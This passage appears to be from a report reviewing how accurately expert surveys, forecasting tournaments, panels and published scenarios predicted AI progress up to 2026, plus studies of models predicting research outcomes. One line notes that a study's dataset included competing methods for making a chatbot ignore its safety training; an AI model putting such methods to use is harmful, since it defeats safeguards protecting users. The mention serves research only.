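The raw answers show the same effect. Respondents asked when the probability would reach 50% gave a median answer of 20 years, but those asked for the probability at 20 years gave a median of 30%. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The resulting date combines two inconsistent sets of answers, and there is no particular reason to think that the truth lies halfway between them.

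The gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations is larger. In 2023, the 50% date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation made up of those tasks. In 2016, respondents from Europe, North America and Asia all expected the job of AI researcher to take at least 80 years to automate, while the survey's overall forecast for automating all tasks was 45 years.

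Some of the gap may come from how the questions are asked. Only the tasks question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the occupations question, respondents consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate may make full automation seem further off. In 2023 respondents most often named jobs in the "computer and mathematical" category, which looks like a poor guess now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

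Readers mostly see the earlier date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either result. Six gave only the tasks date, and one gave both the tasks and occupations dates.

### Changes over time

Repeating the same questions should at least show whether opinion is changing, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the earlier surveys. The year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The last two surveys were fourteen months apart, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between them.

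The wording effect can't explain this shift, because even the later of the two 2023 dates was 34 years away, compared with 37 years for both forms combined in the 2022 survey. The wider range of conferences does not seem to explain it either, since Grace and colleagues found that adding conferences had no notable effect on opinion.

But the respondents' views of particular milestones changed much less. On the 32 milestones that appeared in both surveys, the 50% date moved earlier by an average of one year, and for 11 of them it moved later. The shape of the average curve probably explains some of the difference. In the 2023 forecast for when machines could do every task, the probability takes 63 years to climb from 50% to 80%, or about half a percentage point a year. When a curve is that flat, a modest change in probability moves the date a lot, so a drop of five or ten points could make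 the headline date a decade later.

Early forecasts look stable between 2016 and 2019, but only in comparisons between different people. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, contacted 2,652 conference authors in late 2019 and used answers from 296. Those respondents gave a 50% date of 2060, against 2058 for the 2016 respondents when analysed in the same way. The 2019 definition was easier to meet, since it required machines to beat the median paid worker at only 90% of economically relevant tasks, so respondents who took the definitions literally should have given an earlier date.

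Zhang and colleagues also went back to the 2016 respondents and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. Over three years, this group's 50% date for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076. The change was not statistically significant, because the group was small and its opinions varied widely. Their views may still have changed, since a real shift of ten years could easily go undetected in a group of 49.

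Forecasts for some specific tasks moved sharply in the other direction. The date by which AI was given a 50% chance of writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034. The original 2016 paper gave 2049 rather than 2059, probably because it combined the same answers differently.

### Milestones that have come due

In 2016 the respondents expected 20 of the 32 milestones to be reached within ten years, so those dates had passed by the middle of 2026. The table compares seven of the forecasts with what happened.

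| Milestone | 50% date in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by then, though few teams were trying |
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by then |
| Translate as well as a bilingual amateur | 2024 | Roughly on time for widely used languages |
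| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could write them in 2021 |
| Write a high-school essay that gets good marks | 2026 | GPT-4 could in 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | AI did so in 2025 |

The near-term forecasts were reasonable for predictions made before the transformer existed, and several were off by three years or less. But the errors have a pattern, as MacIntyre guessed they would. Respondents underestimated progress on writing, code and mathematics, and overestimated it on handling clothes. In 2023 they still thought AI was 22 years from proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals, but it was doing so by 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of other forecasts and found that AI experts were still underestimating progress.

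Large language models were behind most of the milestones reached earlier than forecast, so these surprises are not independent. A forecaster who did not anticipate those models would have predicted dates that were too late for essays, code and mathematics. Counting each milestone as a separate test therefore overstates the evidence about the respondents' skill.

Late milestones are also harder to score than early ones, which show that the task was feasible. The 2023 survey defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. By that standard, the lack of an Angry Birds champion in 2019 does not prove the forecast wrong.

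In 2022, respondents still put the Python milestone years away, even though programmers were already using Codex to write short functions. Their answers are more defensible if the question is read strictly, because it describes a system that gets only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, and Codex had seen many finished sorting programs in training. Still, many respondents probably did not know what existing systems could do. A researcher who works on robot control or statistical theory may follow code generation no more closely than an interested outsider. Forecasts would be easier to interpret if respondents first said whether they thought AI could already do the task.

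### Overconfidence before the outcome

Disagreement within a group can sometimes show that the group is overconfident before the result is known. Suppose ten people give 90% intervals for next year's best score on a benchmark. Five say 20% to 40%, and five say 50% to 80%. Because the two ranges don't overlap, at least half of the group will be wrong whatever the score is.

Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning researcher, found overconfidence in a survey of his readers. He asked them for 90% confidence intervals on questions about the future of AI, and on one question the intervals were so narrow that at most half could contain the answer. Respondents who are right 50% of the time on one question would need to be right every time on four others to average 90%. The readers chose to take part and were not a sample of AI researchers, so their overconfidence may not be typical of the field.

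The AI Impacts respondents do not clearly fail the same test on the tasks question. About 85% of those who named dates put the 10% point no more than 20 years away, and about 85% put the 90% point at least 15 years away, so most of their ranges overlap. They may still be overconfident, but in their case we can learn that only from the outcome.

### What respondents think drives progress

Nearly all of these questions are about the pace of progress. The 2023 survey came closest to asking about its source. It listed five inputs to AI research and asked how much less progress there would have been with only half as much of each over the previous decade. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have reduced progress the most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have reduced it the least.

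Opinions varied widely, and so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question. The question also treats the inputs as separate, although the transformer became more valuable as more computation became available to train it. It covers only a past decade. A laboratory deciding whether to put its next hundred researchers on reinforcement learning, training data or new architectures would learn little from the answers.

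A survey could ask researchers to divide 100 points of probability among named research directions and "something else". The replies would show whether the field's expectations were concentrated on one direction or spread across several, but not whether the majority was right. In 2000, for example, most machine learning researchers at NIPS would probably have bet against neural networks.

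## Scored tournaments, expert panels and published scenarios

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on questions with a resolution date. The organisers score every answer and often pay the most accurate forecasters, whereas people who answer a survey lose nothing if they are careless or wrong. Because all participants answer the same questions, the organisers can compare researchers with superforecasters, and both with a simple rule such as assuming that nothing will change.

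### Early tournaments

In August 2021 professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind answered questions set by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, about the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had released. *AI forecasting one year in* gives the MATH forecast for June 2022 as 12.7%. Steinhardt had thought this forecast implied surprisingly fast progress, but that month Google announced Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, which solved about 50%. Forecasters underestimated progress again in Steinhardt's follow-up contest for 2023, and experts underestimated it by more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

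The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, had a wider range of questions, covering benchmark scores, chip performance and the number of research papers on a topic. This mix makes a forecaster's overall score hard to interpret, because a forecaster can do well on quantities that change steadily and still miss a jump in what AI can do.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists, who answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

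Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave the olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated scores on three language model benchmarks. Superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred probabilities of 9%, 7% and 20%, and specialists had given them 21%, 25% and 44%.

The olympiad result is a noisy measure of progress because it depends on which six problems the organisers choose. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* points out that the five problems AI solved in 2025 were all much easier than the hardest one Google's AlphaProof had solved the year before, and that the sixth was much harder. If the exam had included two very hard problems, AI would probably have missed gold. But AlphaProof had come within a point of gold in 2024, so forecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold would have been badly surprised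 by its general performance whatever the 2025 problems were.

Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress on climate technology, so general caution about new technology doesn't explain these errors. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and specialists expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected more change than the superforecasters in both subjects, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

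Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. Predicting no change works well for such questions but poorly for a benchmark on which AI is improving quickly, so the result doesn't show that it is a good way to forecast AI.

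The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend. If five people forecast 20, 35, 45, 60 and 75 for a score that turns out to be 50, the median is off by 5 points, while the forecasters are off by 17 on average. If a shared mistake had lowered every forecast by 20 points, the median and the average forecaster would both be off by 25. A median reduces errors that differ from person to person, but the errors about AI were mostly shared underestimates.

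The organisers had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with the probability that people gave to a catastrophe by 2100.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

The website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI analysed the results. The table gives the median forecasts for five benchmarks. Its starting scores include those of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, while the survey was open.

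| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast beat a forecast of no change on all five outcomes. Forecasters who also gave 80% intervals were well calibrated on benchmarks, with about 81% of the intervals containing the result on average. However, this tests calibration on only five outcomes, no matter how many people forecast each one.

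These forecasters had some advantages over those of 2021 and 2022. They were predicting only about a year ahead, the survey gave them recent scores to start from, and many of them could see from o3 that training models to reason had produced a large jump. They also followed AI closely and took rapid progress seriously. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But that belief doesn't seem to have made them more accurate, since respondents who expected such machines later predicted the benchmark scores just as well.

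The nearly perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. Before o3, the median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result, and after o3 it was about 10% above, so the errors cancelled out. OpenAI measured the starting score of 24% itself. In Epoch AI's own test of o3, the best score was closer to 19%.

Forecasts of how much AI would matter outside the benchmarks were less accurate. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological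 and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers and advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Respondents had a shorter and less reliable record to extrapolate from for revenue than for most of the benchmarks, and nobody had a good record of how public concern responds to AI. Epoch AI recommends collecting more data of this kind. That would help people forecast gradual trends, but it would not have shown respondents that revenue was about to grow nearly fivefold in a year.

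### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The readers of AI Digest chose to take part, and most of those who worked in AI were early in their careers. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, instead recruits people whom a government might consult. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The panel began in June 2025 and runs a new survey, or wave, roughly every month. For most quantities, panelists estimate the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles, and give written reasons.

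Three of the panel's forecasts about AI capabilities can already be compared with results.

| Median expert's forecast | Date of forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75% on FrontierMath by 2030 | 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | November–December 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| A time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |

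Only 23% of the experts expected a FrontierMath score of 90% or more by 2030, while the public's median was 50%. Computer scientists' forecasts hardly differed from those of economists or policy specialists on this or most other questions, so knowing how the systems work gave them no visible advantage.

The coding result is less precise than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* takes the 33% from the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems that changes over time. A reader replied that the hard set then had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The leading models before it had each solved one, though not all the same one, and together they had solved three. With so few problems, a score of 33% is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from about 12% to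 62%. The forecast of 14% for 2026 was still too low, because the question resolves to the highest score, which is already at least 33%.

The panelists' expectations are clearer from their forecasts of time horizons, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports from the survey's eighth wave. The best horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the panel forecast 3.4 hours by the end of the year. That would take a doubling about every seven months, which was the average rate since 2019. At the four-month rate seen since 2024, the horizon would have reached about 6.4 hours. The median expert also gave even odds that AI would not manage eight-hour tasks at 80% success until 2030 or later, although even the seven-month trend would get there in 2027. The superforecasters' median was 2028. A preview version of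 Anthropic's Mythos model nearly reached the panel's year-end figure while the survey was still open.

Panelists have been changing their minds, though slowly. In the eighth wave, 264 experts and superforecasters again answered a question from the first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The same people answered both times, so the increases can't come from a change in who responded. The next two waves, which the institute published as *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covered subjects such as catastrophes, democratic decline and life expectancy, most of which will take longer to score.

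#### A forecast of what forecasters would say

LEAP asked its expert panel what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of AI progress. The answer for "rapid" was 23%, which became one of LEAP's most quoted results, but as the probability experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that the predicted share of panelists and the probability of rapid progress can be quite different.

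Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the expert expects 85% of the panel to call it rapid, and if it doesn't, 20% will call it rapid anyway. The expected share is

$$0.23 \times 85\% + 0.77 \times 20\% = 35\%$$

so an expert who wants the best expected score under a squared-error rule, which LEAP used, should answer 35%. Under a rule that penalises the absolute size of the error, the best answer is 20%, because that is the more likely of the two outcomes. Neither answer is the expert's probability of rapid progress. Nobody knows how many panelists worked through this, and at least one superforecaster admitted to having misread the question, which came with more than three pages of scenario descriptions.

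The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It defended the design on the grounds that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the organisers can still score the forecast by counting the panel's votes. titotal accepts this and suggests asking experts for both their own probability and their prediction about the panel. That would be better, since the score would still reward careful answers and readers would learn what the experts believe. The mistake affected one of 18 questions and none of the forecasts in the table above.

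### Why the forecasts were too low

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, was more optimistic than most panelists, but he predicted only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, as AI Digest readers had predicted months earlier. The panel's longer forecasting period therefore can't fully explain why it did worse.

Todd attributes his errors to two main causes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue or slow to its earlier rate, and he often chose a figure halfway between. He also assumed that equal gains in percentage points were equally hard. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just doubled a tiny score may be about to make a large visible gain. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the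 end of 2025 and his forecasts then improved. He predicted a horizon of about 6 hours at 80% success for the end of 2026, roughly what the faster trend implied.

The first of these causes would be a reasonable response to uncertainty. If a forecaster gives two trends equal odds, a figure between them is a sensible median, even though it will look too low if the faster trend continues. It becomes a bias only if the forecaster keeps giving the slower trend the same weight after a year of evidence against it. The eighth wave suggests that many LEAP panelists were doing this in the spring of 2026.

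Todd also compared groups of forecasters and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts did better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may be too high. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

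### Mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher did not expect AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median answer was 60% by 2040, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%. The panel's figure for 2030 was 20%, according to the news site Aigazine. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027.

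In September 2026 AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations that describe flowing liquids and gases. Todd writes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt had written that it was obvious that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, was not clearly on the horizon. He listed obstacles such as long-term planning and unclear rewards, but added that some or all of them might be solved soon. A proof found with AI settled the hypothesis in November 2026.

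The forecasts imply similar chances for any particular year, though they sound very different. If the chance were the same every year, the survey's median of 2054 would mean about 2% a year. Todd's 7% would mean about 3% a year, assuming he answered at about the same time as the panel. The panel's figures would mean about 4% a year up to 2030 and 6% a year up to 2040. Most people would have put the chance lower in the first year, so these figures are probably too high for that year. None of these forecasts would have led a mathematics department to prepare for 2026.

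The panel will still score well on the question as written. A forecast of 60% by 2040 has a Brier score of 0.16 now that the event has happened, even though it happened 14 years before the deadline. A deadline question rewards forecasters for thinking that something will eventually happen, but not for knowing when. Asking for the probability by several dates, as LEAP often does, partly solves this problem.

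Todd gives two reasons for his own 7%. He did not expect AI to master FrontierMath so quickly, and he thought there might be a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new ideas. The second was a sensible doubt about what the benchmark measured, but in this case AI crossed the gap within months, so FrontierMath was a better guide to research mathematics than he had feared.

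A few people did expect something like this, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whose July 2025 forecast Todd mentions. The AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but one correct forecast by a well-known optimist is weak evidence of skill unless someone also counts the forecasts that failed.

### Scenarios

A scenario describes a sequence of events, so it can cover the sources of progress as well as its speed. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, spent part of a weekend workshop writing *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the next five years. Nardo (2026) checks the scenario's claims one at a time in *Forecasting alpha is running out*.

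Most of Kokotajlo's technical claims were right. He expected systems that predict text to become chatbots, then reason by writing notes to themselves, and then work as agents. He put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which was roughly correct, and expected 2026 to be the age of the AI assistant. He did much worse on politics and culture. The surge of AI propaganda was smaller than he had feared, the internet did not split into separate ideological versions, and he now thinks he was probably wrong that AI would shift people's political views.

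This is one of the best public forecasts of the source of progress. Kokotajlo made it without a radically new concept, by combining existing language models with longer reasoning and the ability to act. But people remember the essay because so much of it came true, and nobody has counted how many of the other scenarios from 2021 were wrong.

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and rapidly becomes superintelligent. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that, on numerical measures, events were moving about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that pace, something the scenario places 20 months after publication would happen after about 31 months.

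That figure depends on how the predictions are weighted. Seven of the 15 were about computation, so the authors averaged within each category first. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. The individual measures also differed a great deal:

- The scenario had the best SWE-Bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
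- OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- METR's time horizons at 80% success were moving at 1.04 times the pace of the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had published, which contained an error.

By mid-2026 events had caught up somewhat with the scenario, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put their pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. Todd adds that the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. A political prediction failed, as one had in Kokotajlo's earlier essay. China had not centralised its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were still competing.

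*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) then moved the forecasts sharply earlier. It focuses on the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most optimistic of the group, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. In November the whole group thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

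The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone (about 2^0.8). Less than three months earlier, even their model with Kokotajlo's assumptions had produced a probability of less than 4% for an acceleration that large by November. They concluded that the model was wrong but were not sure which part.

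A result with a probability below 4% is a good reason to doubt a model, but METR's range for the overall speed-up went as low as 1.3-fold. At that low end, the same calculation gives an acceleration from AI of only about 1.2, which would have been much less surprising. Several simpler extrapolations, used to check the new forecast, gave dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028. Most of the methods depend on recent figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they used separate evidence.

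### How many surprises there were

Forecasters underestimated AI in 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026, on mathematics, coding, general knowledge and revenue. If these errors were independent, the evidence for a lasting bias would be overwhelming. The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament show how much this assumption matters. If the questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four outcomes would make those outcomes about 65 times as likely under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If all four questions measured the same surprise, the ratio would be only between 2 and 4, as it is for each question separately.

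The misses were probably closer to one surprise than to four, because larger language models that wrote out their reasoning raised scores on several benchmarks at once in 2022. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers then improved mathematics, coding and time horizons together from late 2024, and AI's contribution to AI research may have been a third cause in 2026. If a fair median is equally likely to be too high or too low, three independent surprises would all be towards faster progress one time in eight. That is suggestive, but much weaker evidence than a list of missed benchmarks appears to be.

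Forecasters also tend to change their minds together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a set of well-known forecasters and shows that in 2025 only Todd moved to an earlier date for AGI. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier. These forecasters read the same reports and respond to the same new models, so agreement among ten of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten separate investigations.

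The size of the errors is better evidence of a problem than their number. By 2026, FrontierMath scores had already passed the experts' forecast for 2030, and three-quarters of the experts had not expected 90% even by 2030. Forecasters also kept underestimating progress after a faster trend had become visible. But the AI Digest median was too high for SWE-Bench Verified, AI 2027 predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures, and company leaders usually predicted advances too early. Adding a fixed amount to every AI forecast to correct for past underestimation would have made some of these forecasts worse. Using the recent trend and a scale suited to percentages would have corrected much of the error, and the same reasoning applies to future forecasts.

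The forecasts scored so far are also a biased sample. A question about whether something will happen by 2040 can resolve early only if it happens. Suppose forecasters in 2026 answer 100 such questions, each with a true chance of 50% spread evenly over the remaining years, and correctly give 50% for all of them. Three or four would resolve in the first year, all as yes, and a reader who looked only at those would conclude that the forecasters had put the chances far too low. The Navier–Stokes solution counts against the panel only because it came much earlier than the panel's forecasts for nearer dates implied. Questions about a score on a fixed date, such as those in the AI Digest survey, don't have this problem.

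Many of the 2022 tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists gave it 9%.

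## Experiments on picking the better of two research ideas

A laboratory usually has more ideas than it can test, so it needs to know which will work best. Researchers study this choice by describing two ideas for reaching the same goal, leaving out the results, and asking people or language models which idea scored higher. Both ideas have already been tested, so the researchers can check the predictions without waiting years.

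### Experts against a trained model

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took each pair of ideas from a single conference paper that had compared them on at least three benchmarks. The winner was the idea that did better on more of the benchmarks. In one pair, both ideas were methods of getting a chatbot to ignore its safety training. There were 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. Every test pair included at least one idea from after June 2024, the cutoff date of GPT-4.1, the OpenAI model that was the study's main focus.

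Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, training it further on the 6,000 older pairs with the winners marked. They also gave it a program that found and summarised related papers from before the cutoff. This system picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. With the paper search but no fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and o3 did little better.

For comparison, 25 researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the pairs. Five people considered each pair, for about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%).

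The system got only seven more of the 45 pairs right than the experts did. If the experts and the system made their mistakes independently, the system alone would have been right on about 15 pairs and the experts alone on about 8. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five, so this is weak evidence that the system beats experts. The evidence that it beats guessing is much stronger, because that comparison uses all 1,585 pairs. The 45 pairs were probably harder than most, since the system did worse on them too.

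The experts showed little sign of skill on these pairs. Each agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement among conference reviewers. But five people flipping coins would each agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the human score to 60%, but this selects the best of five people after seeing their results on about nine pairs each. The best of five coin-flippers, selected the same way, would average 69%. Experts might still do better with more time or on easier pairs.

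### What guessing would score

Language models often change their answer when the two ideas are presented in the opposite order. Wen and colleagues therefore asked about each pair in both orders and counted the model as wrong unless it chose the better idea both times. Under this rule, a model that answers at random each time scores 25% on average, and one that always picks the first idea scores 0%. A model that guesses at random but picks the same idea in both orders scores 50% on average.

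Counting inconsistent answers as wrong may understate the untuned models' accuracy. Suppose a model gives consistent answers on 80% of pairs and is right on 65% of those. It scores 52%, about the same as untuned GPT-4.1, but flipping a coin for the other pairs would raise its expected score to 62%. The experts answered each pair only once, so the rule did not lower their score. The rule can't explain the trained system's lead, but it does weaken the claim that untuned models are no better than chance at predicting which ideas work.

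### Failures that never reached a paper

Researchers rarely publish a new method that lost to the old ones, so in a pair from a published paper, the paper's own idea usually wins. A model could score well by learning to recognise that idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this by measuring accuracy separately on pairs that the newer idea won and pairs that the older idea won. The system was about equally accurate on both, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut. It was slightly more likely to pick ideas with longer descriptions. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not noticeably reduce its accuracy.

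They then had a language model suggest other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical idea, and tested 289 of them. The system's accuracy averaged 81.3% when a shortcut favored the better idea and 68.5% when the shortcut favored the worse one. The system therefore seems to rely partly on such features, but no single one explains its accuracy. Testing the shortcuts one at a time could still miss reliance on a combination of them.

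None of these checks can correct for failed ideas that were never published. To partly address this, Wen and colleagues tested the system on 33 unpublished ideas, each paired with the standard method it was meant to improve on. The system picked the better option in 21 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. Random guessing may be too easy a comparison, because always choosing the standard method would also have scored above 50% if most of the new ideas lost.

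Comparing computer programs avoids the problem, because researchers can run every candidate and keep the bad ones in the dataset. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, made 18,438 pairs from 895 programs that AI agents had written for 26 machine learning tasks. Without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. Models that haven't been fine-tuned for the task can therefore do better than guessing, even when the candidates include weak ones.

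Newer models are better at this. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had language models propose 288 changes to working programs, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it while still seeming plausible. Five models then predicted the new scores. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time, and the weakest model, Kimi K3, did so 69% of the time. Predicting the size of the change was harder. R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship, was 0.49 for Opus 5.5 and 0.13 for Kimi K3.

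Opus 5.5's predictions were, if anything, slightly too large, since the score changed by about 0.8 units (0.49/0.61) for each unit of change it predicted. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that all five models underestimate large changes, because Opus 5.5's predictions rose by only 0.61 for each unit of actual change. That is a less fair test, because any sensible forecaster with incomplete information will predict less extreme results than the most extreme ones that occur. The tasks were small, with runs of at most 15 minutes, and each change was run only once.

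### Training on leaderboards

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan built 11,488 pairs of research ideas from leaderboards, which list the scores that different papers report on the same benchmark. They fine-tuned a small model with 8 billion weights, and it picked the winner in 77.1% of 869 test pairs. GPT-5 without fine-tuning was right 61.1% of the time. The small model was right about 71% of the time when the two scores were close and about 85% of the time when they were further apart.

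This is a weaker test of forecasting than it appears, because the training and test ideas come from the same years. A model could learn from a 2022 paper which kinds of idea had succeeded and use that to judge a pair from 2020, but a forecaster in 2020 could not have read that paper. The two ideas in a pair may also come from papers that used different amounts of data or computation. Wen and colleagues avoided this difference by keeping each pair within one paper.

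Mule and colleagues also tried 705 pairs from outside language processing, with results from 2024 or later. None of their models scored above 49%, and GPT-5 scored 46%. These figures are hard to interpret because guessing can score anywhere from 0% to 50% under the same rule about order. Their more convincing result is that a model with no training on the earlier study's data scored 67.5% on that study's test pairs. Some of what a model learns from past results therefore seems to carry over to new comparisons.

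### Ratings before and after the work

Funders and conference organisers normally rely on people's ratings of ideas, not on trained models. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well such ratings match ratings of the finished research. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly gave each one an idea from either a human expert or an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out their ideas, and each wrote a short paper. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from then rated the results.

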